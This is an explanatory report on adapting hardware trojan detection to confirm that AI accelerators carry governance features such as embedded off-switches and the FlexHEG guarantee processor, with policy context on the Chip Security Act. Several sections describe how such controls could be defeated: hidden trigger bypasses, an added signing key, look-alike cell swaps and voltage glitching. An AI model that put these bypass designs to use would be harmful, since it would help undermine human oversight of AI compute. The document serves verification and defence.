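# Using hardware trojan detection to confirm governance features in AI chips

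## Hardware trojans, governance features and the three claims to be confirmed

A hardware trojan is a hidden, unwanted change that someone makes to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. Researchers have spent well over a decade developing ways to find such changes, mainly for armed forces, aerospace firms, banks and other users who depend on chips that others design or make. The methods range from checking a chip's outputs to grinding it down and photographing each layer.

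Some proposed AI rules and international agreements would require accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs) to carry a governance feature, meaning a circuit that reports on, limits or authorises the chip's use. For example, a usage licence check stops or slows the chip if it has no valid licence. Such a rule is of little use unless someone can confirm that the manufactured chips contain the feature and that nobody has built in a way round it. Trojan detection could supply methods for this, but it was developed to find unwanted circuits, and an inspector of AI chips also has to confirm that a required circuit is present. No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a governance feature in an AI accelerator, so any conclusion about that case is an inference from experiments on other chips.

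### From specification to packaged chip

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes how a chip design passes from one company to the next. The design begins as a written specification. Engineers turn it into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and usually buy some existing blocks from other firms. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small, ready-made layouts of a gate or storage element. Other software then positions the cells and routes the wires, producing a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that describes the geometry of every layer of the chip.

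Most chip designers own no factory and send the layout file to a foundry. The foundry makes masks from the file and uses them to print the layers onto silicon wafers. The foundry or another firm tests the chips and seals each one in a package, and assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards. Testing depends on extra wiring that designers add so engineers can read the chip's internal state. Manufacturers often encrypt or destroy this access after testing. If they leave it in place, it could help an inspector but also give a cheat a ready-made way into the chip.

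Someone could alter the circuit at almost every step. A circuit block bought from a supplier may already contain a trojan. A rogue engineer or a corrupted design tool can add logic to the code or the netlist. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person with access to the files at the hand-over to the foundry can replace one standard cell with another from the same library. Ordinary production will then carry the change into silicon. A foundry that cheats as an organisation can do more, such as changing the doping of existing transistors (the impurities that set their electrical behaviour) without any obvious change in how the chip looks. The chip's logic is fixed once the silicon exists, but a packaging firm can still add components, and a distributor can swap the whole device.

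Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly score the effort of inserting a trojan at each of these opportunities as κ/τ. κ runs from 1 (readable code) to 5 (finished device) according to how much reverse engineering the attacker needs, and τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. Altering the code at an outside design house scores 0.5, altering the layout at a foundry 1.5, and exchanging finished devices 2.5. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but their order is plausible, and it implies that cheating is easiest before the layout file is produced. An inspector who compares a finished chip with its layout file will catch changes that the foundry made but miss anything that was already in the file.

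### Trigger and payload

Engineers divide a trojan into a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (what it does once active). *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) gives an example that takes two lines of code. The trigger compares the two halves of an incoming byte and fires when the byte reads the same in both directions, as 10011001 does. The payload blocks a reset, so a counter that should return to zero on command keeps its old value and later operations go wrong. Sixteen of the 256 possible bytes would set this trojan off, so an attacker who wanted to escape testing would choose a longer pattern or a sequence of patterns.

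Triggers and payloads can vary almost without limit, and researchers have proposed several ways to classify them. Some trojans are always on, while others activate when particular values appear inside the circuit, a counter runs out, or a sensor or antenna picks up an outside signal. The payload may change the chip's function, leak data, wear the chip out or stop it from working. Most trojans add or delete gates, but some only thin a wire or weaken a transistor. Sisejkovic and colleagues also count removed or bypassed logic as a trojan. That broad definition is useful here because the simplest way to defeat a licence check may be to remove logic.

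They also separate trojans that require knowledge of the design from those that anyone could insert without it. Defeating a particular governance feature requires this knowledge. The company that designed the chip already has it, but an outsider would have to get it by reverse engineering.

No one knows how often hardware trojans are inserted in practice. Sisejkovic and colleagues found no confirmed case outside the laboratory, only allegations such as the claim that trojans disabled a Syrian radar before an air strike. They add that a company that found a trojan might well not disclose it.

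### Governance features, and who distrusts whom

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Several, such as cloud billing records and customer identity checks, need no special circuit. The ones relevant to trojan detection are on the chip or beside it, and include licence checks and meters that count operations. Ansari classes on-chip meters as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes licence checks that let hardware run at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed licence. Intel already sells some processors that work on a similar principle. The next section covers two detailed proposals, embedded off-switches spread across the chip and a separate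 "guarantee processor" known as FlexHEG.

In mid-November 2026 the US Congress was considering whether to include a related measure, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill. The act aims to reveal whether exported AI chips have been smuggled. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a cosponsor says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could carry out the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits, so the act could become law without requiring any new circuits.

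The checks an inspector must make depend on whom the inspector distrusts. Writers on arms control call the party that checks compliance the verifier and the party under inspection the prover. In export control, the verifier is a government that mostly trusts the chip's maker and distrusts its owner, so the main worry is tampering after sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a remedy for large-scale smuggling.

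Agreements between rival states are harder to verify, because the prover may control the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that a state could use a supply-chain attack to disable or fake a chip's activity logs without detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the verifier's distrust of chip designers and manufacturers as one of the main obstacles to relying on chip security, above all between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assume the opponent is a well-resourced state. They write that remote location checks work only if the manufactured chips have the correct mechanisms and resist tampering.

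A lecture by Tehranipoor, in *Hardware Trojan*, sets out seven combinations of suspects, drawn from the three parties that can insert a trojan during design and fabrication: the seller of ready-made blocks, the chip's developer and the foundry. An American agency checking a chip designed in the United States and made abroad may suspect only the foundry. If the United States and China inspected each other's domestically produced accelerators, each would have to suspect all three parties, as would anybody who buys a finished commercial chip. Much of the research assumes an easier case. Dorschel and colleagues and Sisejkovic and colleagues both assume the original designer is honest. An experiment built on that assumption tests whether the foundry followed the design, but not whether the design itself contains a bypass.

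### Present, connected, unaltered

A verifier needs to confirm three separate claims about a governance feature:

- **Present:** the feature is on the chip.
- **Connected:** the feature really governs the computation.
- **Unaltered:** nobody has changed the feature or its surroundings so as to defeat it.

A much simplified licence check shows why one claim does not guarantee the next. Let the signal R be 1 when software requests a computation, and let L be 1 when the licence circuit has found a valid licence. An AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, combines them into an enable signal E. The chip's arithmetic units run only while E is 1:

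E = R AND L

Suppose someone cuts the wire carrying L and ties that input of the gate to a constant 1. The equation becomes E = R. The licence circuit is still present, and it still verifies licences and reports the correct status when an inspector queries it, but the chip computes whether or not it has a licence.

Suppose instead that the wire is intact and someone has added an OR gate, whose output is 1 when either input is 1, together with a trigger T:

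E = R AND (L OR T)

T stays at 0 until a 64-bit register holds a secret value. In ordinary use the feature is present and connected, so withdrawing the licence stops the chip. An owner who knows the secret value can load it and compute without a licence.

| Request R | Licence L | Trigger T | E as designed | E with L disconnected | E with the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
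| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tester can immediately expose the disconnected chip by withdrawing the licence and requesting a computation, as the middle row shows, but the chip with the trojan passes this test. If the tester tried random values in the register, each attempt would have a one in 2^64 chance (about one in 18 quintillion) of setting T to 1.

Someone could cheat without changing this gate, by adding a second enable wire to the arithmetic units or a spare block of units outside the gate's control. E = R AND L would still hold, but it would no longer control whether the chip can compute. Any change that lets the chip compute without obeying the feature is a bypass, and it can sit anywhere on the chip, so the third claim has to cover the surroundings as well as the feature.

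### Positive and negative claims

The claims also differ in the kind of evidence they need. Harack and colleagues say that in all arms control, it is often easy to show that something exists but very often hard to show that it doesn't. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks the capability, it must supply a lot of varied evidence, and doubt may remain.

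"Present" is a positive claim. The prover declares where the feature is, and the verifier inspects that location or tests the feature with a task that only it could perform. "Connected" is also largely positive, because the verifier needs to see only once that changing L changes what the chip does. It becomes more of a negative claim when the verifier asks whether the signal controls every arithmetic unit.

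"Unaltered" has two parts. The first is that the feature's own gates match the design. They form a short, known list, so an inspector could in principle check them one by one. The second is that no bypass exists anywhere on the chip, which means that in every state the chip can reach, no unit computes while L is 0. Tehranipoor sets a similar standard for ready-made blocks, which should do exactly what the specification requires, "nothing less, nothing more". Ordinary testing is better at confirming "nothing less", because the specification lists what to check, whereas nobody can list everything a malicious designer might have added.

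Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors in other fields handle this problem. They start from declarations, search separately for omissions, and rely on a key input being finite, so that the more of it the prover accounts for, the less remains for cheating. Each of these methods has a counterpart for chips. The layout file can serve as the declaration. The die, the bare piece of silicon, has a finite area, and Tehranipoor mentions a design method that fills all unused space with self-testing circuitry, leaving no room for a trojan to be added.

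If both sides accept one complete layout file, confirming that no bypass exists means showing that the file contains no bypass and that the chip matches the file everywhere. The second task is a series of positive checks, and it is difficult because there are so many of them. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, has 80 billion transistors. Whether anyone could do this on a finished AI chip is disputed, as a later section explains. Filling the chip's empty space does not protect against swapping one cell for another of the same size.

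### Reference chips, measurements and errors

Many detection methods compare a chip with a reference, usually a golden chip, meaning one trusted to match the design. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that interpreting images of a chip becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline. Between rival states, finding a source for the golden chip would be difficult. If the prover's designer put a bypass into the layout file, every chip made from that file would contain it, including the supposed reference, and comparison would find no difference between the compromised chips.

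Some comparisons use a side channel, a physical trace of the chip's activity. Extra gates leak a little current even when idle and draw more when they switch. They also change the chip's electromagnetic emission, and they can slow the signals on nearby wires. Tehranipoor expresses the effect on supply current as a percentage:

sensitivity = (I_tampered − I_original) / I_original × 100%

Trojan-free chips also differ from one another, because every production run introduces small differences in transistor dimensions, in the thickness of insulating layers and in the voltage at which transistors switch. This process variation can hide a trojan's effect. The size of an accelerator makes the effect even harder to detect. One proposal that Ansari describes uses security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. A block of that size is about one two-millionth of an H100, so if current were proportional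 to transistor count, adding or removing one would change the total current by about 0.00005%. A bypass could be far smaller. Measuring a small region, or switching off most of the chip, would make the change a larger share of the measured current.

A test can raise an alarm about a genuine chip (a false positive) or fail to raise one about an altered chip (a false negative). Dorschel and colleagues show how false negatives can arise even with good images. Every cell library they examined contained pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same, in the available electron-microscope images. In some pairs, one cell supplies a constant 0 and the other a constant 1. For example, a licence check might have an override input for factory testing, which the designer ties to 0 before production. Replacing the constant-0 cell with the matching constant-1 cell would switch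 the override on permanently, but the feature would still seem present, connected and unaltered to an inspector looking at such images.

Altered chips are likely to be rare, so even a low false positive rate could make most alarms false. If 100 in a million chips were altered, a test that catches 95% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones would raise about 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 would be correct. In an agreement between states, each alarm could become an accusation, so the verifier would need a slower and more certain second test. The number of false negatives the parties can accept is partly a political choice. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to provide evidence of tampering, comparable to nuclear inspection, and not promise absolute protection.

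### The families of detection methods

The methods differ in what the examiner does, what the examiner must already trust, and which of the three claims they can test. The last column below is an inference from how each family of methods works, since researchers developed them to look for trojans rather than to confirm governance features.

| Family | What the examiner does | What the examiner must trust | Claims it could address |
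|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal verification | Checks code, netlist or layout against written requirements before manufacture | The specification and the checking tools | All three, but only for the design |
| Logic testing | Applies chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones | The list of expected outputs | Mainly connected |
| Side-channel analysis | Measures power use, electromagnetic emission or signal delay | A golden chip, or in golden-chip-free methods a model or a comparison with other chips or other parts of the same chip | Mainly unaltered |
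| Imaging | Photographs the circuitry, either by removing layers or by looking through the silicon | The layout file or reference images | Present, and parts of connected and unaltered |
| Self-test and run-time monitoring | Reads results from checking circuits on the chip | The checking circuits themselves | Connected and unaltered, including during use |

Combining families of detection techniques is common advice. Tehranipoor recommends pairing logic testing, which works better on very small trojans, with side-channel analysis, which works better on large ones. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of checks at the design and fabrication stages concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacks they considered include malicious third-party circuit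 blocks, changes to doping and the substitution of a different die inside the package, none of which can be patched once the chips are in use.

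## The features to be confirmed: embedded off-switches and the FlexHEG guarantee processor

The feature's design determines what an inspector has to look for. Two proposals from 2025 are detailed enough to work from. One spreads thousands of small off-switches through the accelerator. The other, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate processor between the accelerator and the outside world and seals both in a protective enclosure.

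### The embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block performs a small operation that the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or routing a data packet, but only while the block holds a current authorisation. The chip is therefore off by default. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

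Authorisation works in a cycle:

1. A random number generator inside the block produces a 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid for that nonce only.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, a counter called the usage allowance goes up by a set amount.
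4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block's essential logic stops. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

An owner can reuse an old licence only if the same nonce comes up again. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching that of any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10^-25.

The signature checker accounts for nearly all of a block's size. A compact published version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000. The random number generator can be as small as 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Petrie gives no price but lists other drawbacks. The blocks would complicate the chip's physical layout, a faulty block could stop a legitimate user, and sending out the nonces takes about 10 kilobytes, which might worry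 the operator of an isolated data centre.

The many blocks are meant to force an attacker who already has the chip to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. They give less protection against someone who changes the design before manufacture, because one edit to the block's design appears in every copy. To address this, Petrie recommends auditing the final design and imaging a sample of manufactured chips. Petrie also recommends auditing the layout to ensure that several blocks control every route for computation and data, in case an owner runs only workloads that avoid the blocks.

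Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a single flaw would not unlock all of them. Some blocks would use a permanent licence counter instead of a random number generator, because the integrity of a random number generator is hard to verify. A drawback of this variety is that an inspector would have fewer matching copies of each kind to compare, rather than thousands of identical blocks.

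### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG is designed to do more than switch a chip off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, describes a system that could let a state prove, for instance, that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. Each accelerator and its memory would share an enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules and sign statements about the result. It could also enforce the rules by blocking the accelerator. For example, the processor might require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived.

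*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours a version with an "interlock", a component that forms the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. Its main advantage for an inspector is that the accelerator can remain a black box. If everything must pass through the interlock, the inspector can concentrate on that smaller, simpler device. The makers could publish the interlock's design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

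How much traffic the interlock governs depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. A modified network card would be fairly easy to add to existing machines, but traffic that stays on NVLink would not pass through it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all PCIe traffic would take 0.5% of an H100's computing power, all NVLink traffic 3% and all memory traffic 11%. An interlock close to the memory would therefore probably be much larger than one of Petrie's security blocks and easier to find.

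The guarantee processor could be on the accelerator's own die, on a separate small die in the same package, or in a device added to the board later. Putting it on the main die makes it hard to remove, and because the same masks print both circuits, nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development. An added device would arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Petrie and Aarne also note that scattering FlexHEG circuits throughout the accelerator would make them harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie's embedded off-switch has the same trade-off.

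The enclosure protects the hardware after manufacture. One option is to surround the hardware with a fine conducting mesh and measure the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone cuts through it. The system could respond by erasing its secret keys or destroying the accelerator with a voltage surge. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though at an unknown cost per device.

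A working enclosure would also keep inspectors out. They would have to examine the chips before sealing or sacrifice some sealed units. If they examined the chips before sealing, they would also need to know that nobody swapped a chip between inspection and sealing.

### What the three claims mean for each design

Each design implies what an inspector would have to confirm, although neither proposal divides its requirements into the three claims (present, connected and unaltered).

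| Claim | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG with an interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The die contains every declared block, each with its nonce source, signature checker, key, allowance counter and essential logic | The guarantee processor and interlock are on the die, in the package or on the board, and the enclosure surrounds them and the accelerator |
| Connected | Each block's essential logic stops at zero allowance, and every route for computation and data depends on several blocks | All data and instructions pass through the interlock, and the guarantee processor can stop them |
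| Unaltered | Gates, wires and keys match the design, nonces are unpredictable, and the chip has no uncontrolled units or hidden way to raise an allowance | Circuits, firmware and keys match the approved versions, the accelerator has no extra port or link, and the enclosure's sensors work |

The off-switch is entirely on the chip, so chip inspection could in principle address every item in its column. FlexHEG also includes a circuit board, an enclosure and a lot of code. Trojan detection could help confirm its silicon, but even a perfect match between the guarantee processor and its layout file would not show which firmware the processor was running.

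A damaging change to a security block could be as small as a second public key. If someone at the design company added one next to the genuine key, whoever held the matching private key could also issue licences. Every block would still accept genuine licences and stop without a licence, so the feature would pass a simple test of whether it was connected. A key wired into the circuit appears in the layout file, where an inspector could read it. But some of Petrie's alternative blocks store secrets in antifuses, tiny one-time switches that the maker sets after manufacture, and the layout file does not record those settings.

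### An off-switch is built like a trojan

An off-switch has the two parts of a hardware trojan. The trigger is missing authorisation and the payload is blocked computation. Engineers sometimes call a trojan that counts events and then acts a time bomb, and its logic can be identical to that of an off-switch. R and E are again the request and enable signals. Let A be the remaining allowance, C the number of operations so far, and N the number permitted:

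Off-switch: E = R AND (A > 0)

Time bomb: E = R AND (C < N)

If the off-switch starts with an allowance of N and no new licence arrives, then A = N − C. The allowance is above zero exactly when C is below N, so the two circuits behave the same way. They differ only outside this logic, in that the designer declared the off-switch and a valid licence can extend its allowance.

The off-switch is easier for a tester to activate than a trojan, because anyone can trigger it by withholding a licence, while an attacker makes a trojan's trigger rare. For the chip's owner, though, an off-switch controlled by a rival is very close to a trojan. Petrie therefore requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work or secretly extract data.

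### A formal method that would flag a wanted off-switch

This similarity is a problem for detectors that search for suspicious behaviour. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to search design code for trojans without a trusted copy of the code or a description of what the circuit should do. The method is formal, meaning that software proves a property mathematically for all inputs instead of testing some of them. "Accelerator" in the title means any circuit specialised for one task, and the paper's main test cases were encryption circuits.

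The method applies to "non-interfering" circuits, in which the result for a given input does not depend on inputs that came earlier or later. A circuit that encrypts each message separately is an example. A trojan that waits for a sequence of messages breaks this rule, because the same message has different effects before and after the trigger. The check has four steps:

1. The software sets up two identical copies of the circuit and gives both the same inputs.
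2. It allows each copy to start in any internal state. In one copy a trojan may already be active while in the other it is still dormant.
3. It works out which registers (small storage elements) and outputs the inputs can affect after one clock cycle, after two, and so on, and tries to prove that these always match in the two copies.
4. If a proof fails, the software reports the signals that differ. If every proof succeeds, it lists any registers and outputs that the inputs never reach, because a trojan driven only by a timer could be there.

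Write y(x, s) for the circuit's behaviour on input x from starting state s. The software is trying to prove that

y(x, s) = y(x, s′) for every x, s and s′

Since the starting state can represent any history, the software never has to simulate the trigger sequence. It can detect a trojan triggered after a billion messages as easily as one triggered after two.

Duque Antón and colleagues tested the method on 28 infected designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of trojan examples. Particular message sequences or counters triggered the trojans, which leaked keys, flipped output bits or drained the battery. The method detected all 28, 23 of them in the first clock cycle it checked, and each proof took one to three seconds. The clean AES encryption circuits raised no false alarms, and the clean RSA circuits raised two, which the researchers resolved by hand. They left out three designs whose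 trojans responded only to the current input.

The experiments did not include an off-switch, but the outcome follows from the rule. Suppose a security block adds two numbers, and both copies receive 2 and 3. If one copy starts with an allowance of 10 and the other with 0, the first produces 5 and the second produces nothing. The proof fails and the software reports a possible trojan. If someone deleted the off-switch and left a plain adder, the design would pass. A governance inspector would need the design to pass with the off-switch and fail without it.

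### Reusing detectors that were built to find trojans

The method might still be useful with a change in procedure. When a legitimate part of a circuit depends on history, Duque Antón and colleagues have an engineer examine the alarm and then tell the software to assume that the part has the same value in both copies. An inspector of off-switches could run the check twice. The first run would let the allowances differ between the two copies and should raise an alarm at every declared block, which would show that the computation in the design code depends on the allowance. The second run would assume equal allowances and make similar assumptions about the random number generators. Any remaining alarm would need another explanation, such as a hidden counter.

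The assumption has to be narrow. A trojan might refill the allowance after a secret sequence of inputs. The second run can catch this only if the software also checks after each step that the two allowances are still equal. If a single secret input refills the allowance, even that check fails, because both copies receive the same input and respond in the same way. To rule this out, the inspector would need a separate proof that the allowance rises only after a valid licence.

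The method has two further limits. A GPU's results depend on programs and data it loaded earlier, so a whole AI accelerator is not a non-interfering circuit. Duque Antón and colleagues leave processors to future work, and for now the method might suit individual units such as adders and multipliers. The method also examines code, so a clean result would not show what a foundry later made.

Other detectors could make the same mistake. Duque Antón and colleagues describe an earlier technique that marks circuitry as suspicious if it never affects the outputs during testing. If the testers always supplied a valid licence, the logic that blocks computation would never act, and the technique would mark it. Including some tests without a licence would avoid this.

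Methods that compare a chip with a reference have less difficulty. If the reference contains the off-switch, a correct copy in the chip is not an anomaly, and the method might detect that the switch is missing. These methods are therefore a more natural starting point for confirming a wanted feature, provided both sides trust the reference.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks in late 2026

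Neither design is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. The measure nearest to passage, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office listed it among three chip bills due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the final package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve three such bills, and that the text could appear within days.

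A version from June indicates what the act might require. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The permitted mechanisms include audits, signed statements from trusted companies, and location checks that use secure software or firmware. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical hardware changes. It does not apply to chips inside the United States.

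The feasibility dispute between the semiconductor industry's trade group and Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, is also about location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that Nvidia has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations reply that such checks need validation at global scale. A prototype is good evidence that the basic technique works, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined smuggler. Neither side's case settles whether anyone could build or verify an embedded off-switch.

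In a typical location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check needs a processor, a stored key and a network connection, all of which a modern accelerator already uses for other purposes. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. A chip that runs the location check and one that does not could therefore have identical transistors.

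Whether such a feature is present depends mainly on code, which an owner might change after an inspection. Inspecting the chip would still help. Many devices use Secure Boot, which runs firmware only if it carries the maker's signature, and an inspector could examine the circuits that check the signature and guard the key. Even unaltered circuits might not be enough. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who briefly disturb a chip's supply voltage during the check so that the chip accepts unsigned firmware.

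Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans a bill to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. This seems closer to Petrie's off-switch, but Petrie and Aarne note that modified firmware might be able to enforce licences on existing accelerators. A law requiring only a working licence check could again leave inspectors with little distinctive circuitry to look for.

### An illustrative accelerator

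A hypothetical chip makes it easier to judge whether a detection method is sensitive enough. Suppose an accelerator has 100 billion transistors, of which 100 million are in 2,000 security blocks of 50,000 transistors each. These numbers are illustrative and are not Petrie's. The last row of the table shows the OR-gate bypass from the earlier licence-check example, with one six-transistor gate added to every block.

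| Part | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator | 100,000,000,000 | 100% |
| All 2,000 security blocks | 100,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One security block | 50,000 | 0.00005% |
| One added OR gate in every block | 12,000 | 0.000012% |

A method that could detect a 0.01% change in the whole chip would detect that the entire feature was missing, but a single missing block would be a change 200 times too small for it to detect. The OR gates would be even harder to detect, although they would defeat every block.

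The repetition also helps the inspector. If a cheat had to alter more than half of the blocks, and the inspector could recognise an altered block, a random sample of ten would have less than about a one in 1,000 chance of containing no altered blocks. This check covers only changes inside the blocks, so the inspector would have to search the other 99.9% of the chip to rule out a bypass elsewhere.

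## Logic testing: the MERO experiments and tests of a known mechanism

Chip factories already use logic testing to reject faulty chips. These tests look for accidental defects, which engineers usually model as "stuck-at" faults, in which one wire is permanently 0 or 1. A circuit with 1,000 wires has only 2,000 possible stuck-at faults, so software can go through them all and choose an input that would expose each one.

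This works badly against trojans. The software starts from the original design, so its list does not include gates that someone added later. A trojan also responds to a combination of signals, and the number of combinations is enormous. *MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues that later researchers have used as a standard comparison, gives the example of a circuit with only 451 gates. If a trigger uses up to four signals and the payload alters one, about 100 billion different trojans are possible, far too many to write a test for each. Even if an input activates a trojan, the tester won't detect it unless the effect reaches an output that the tester can read.

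### The arithmetic of rare signals

Some signals inside a chip almost always have the same value. If a circuit checks whether a random byte equals a particular number, for example, its output is 1 only once in 256 times on average. An attacker who wants a trojan to stay dormant during testing can build its trigger from the rare values of several such signals.

Suppose a trigger needs q independent signals to take their rare values at the same time, and each does so with probability p when the input is random. The chance that one random input activates the trigger is

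P = p^q

and the tester will need 1/P random inputs on average.

| Probability p of each rare value | Signals q in the trigger | Chance P per random input | Average inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0016 | 625 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 10^-4 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10^-8 | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 12 | 10^-12 | 1 trillion |
| 0.005 | 8 | 4 × 10^-19 | 2.6 billion billion |

Signals in real circuits are often not independent. Some take their rare values together more often than this formula predicts, and others never can.

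### How MERO chooses its inputs

MERO stands for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence". It looks for inputs that push each rare signal to its rare value many times, in the hope that the signals in an unknown trigger will at some point coincide. It needs the netlist of the trojan-free design and works as follows:

1. Simulate the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and list every signal that takes one of its two values no more than 20% of the time.
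2. Count how many rare signals each input activates, and sort the inputs so that the best come first.
3. Take each input in turn and flip its bits one at a time. Keep a flip only if it increases the number of rare signals activated.
4. Add the improved input to the test set if it activates a rare signal that has not yet reached its target of N activations.
5. Stop when every rare signal has reached the target.

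Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used N = 1,000. The reason for repeating each rare value so often is simple. If one of the trigger's signals takes its rare value N times during the tests, each of the other q − 1 signals will match it in a fraction p of those cases. In a slightly simplified version of their formula, the tests should therefore activate the trigger about

S = N × p^(q−1)

times. With N = 1,000, p = 0.2 and q = 4, S is 8, so the tests will probably activate the trigger. With p = 0.1 and q = 8, S is only 0.0001.

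The experiments were simulations of eight standard academic circuits with 1,010 to 6,500 nodes. For each circuit Chakraborty and colleagues generated 10,000 or 100,000 random trojans and discarded any that no input could activate. These are the average results for triggers with four signals:

| Test set | Triggers activated | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stuck-at tests | 19.7% | 13.4% |
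| 100,000 random inputs | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO needed 14,534 inputs on average, 85% fewer than the random set. Its advantage in coverage was much smaller, because many of these triggers were easy enough for random inputs to find. The detection figures are lower than the activation figures because the effects of some payloads never reached a readable output.

In three of the circuits, Chakraborty and colleagues also tried trojans that count how often a condition occurs and act only when the count is high enough. MERO detected 93.6% of trojans without a counter and 87.7% of those with 32 counting states. An attacker could easily use a much longer counter.

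### Rarer triggers and larger circuits

Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, tested MERO on triggers with eight signals, and it did far worse. It activated 30.7% of the triggers on average across nine circuits, and only 0.2% in a small MIPS processor. The main difficulty was the rarest signals, some of which MERO almost never reached even once because it starts from random inputs and changes one bit at a time.

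Their own method, TARMAC, uses a solver, a program that finds inputs that satisfy a set of logical conditions. TARMAC looks for large groups of rare signals that a single input can activate together. This is efficient because an input that activates 50 rare signals also activates all of the roughly 537 million eight-signal triggers that an attacker could build from them. With the same number of inputs as MERO, TARMAC activated 93.1% of the triggers.

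Later work needs fewer inputs and handles larger circuits. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to assemble these groups of compatible signals. On a MIPS processor with 23,511 gates, the resulting 1,304 inputs activated 97% of four-signal triggers. Neither 25,000 random inputs nor the inputs from a commercial tool for finding manufacturing defects activated any.

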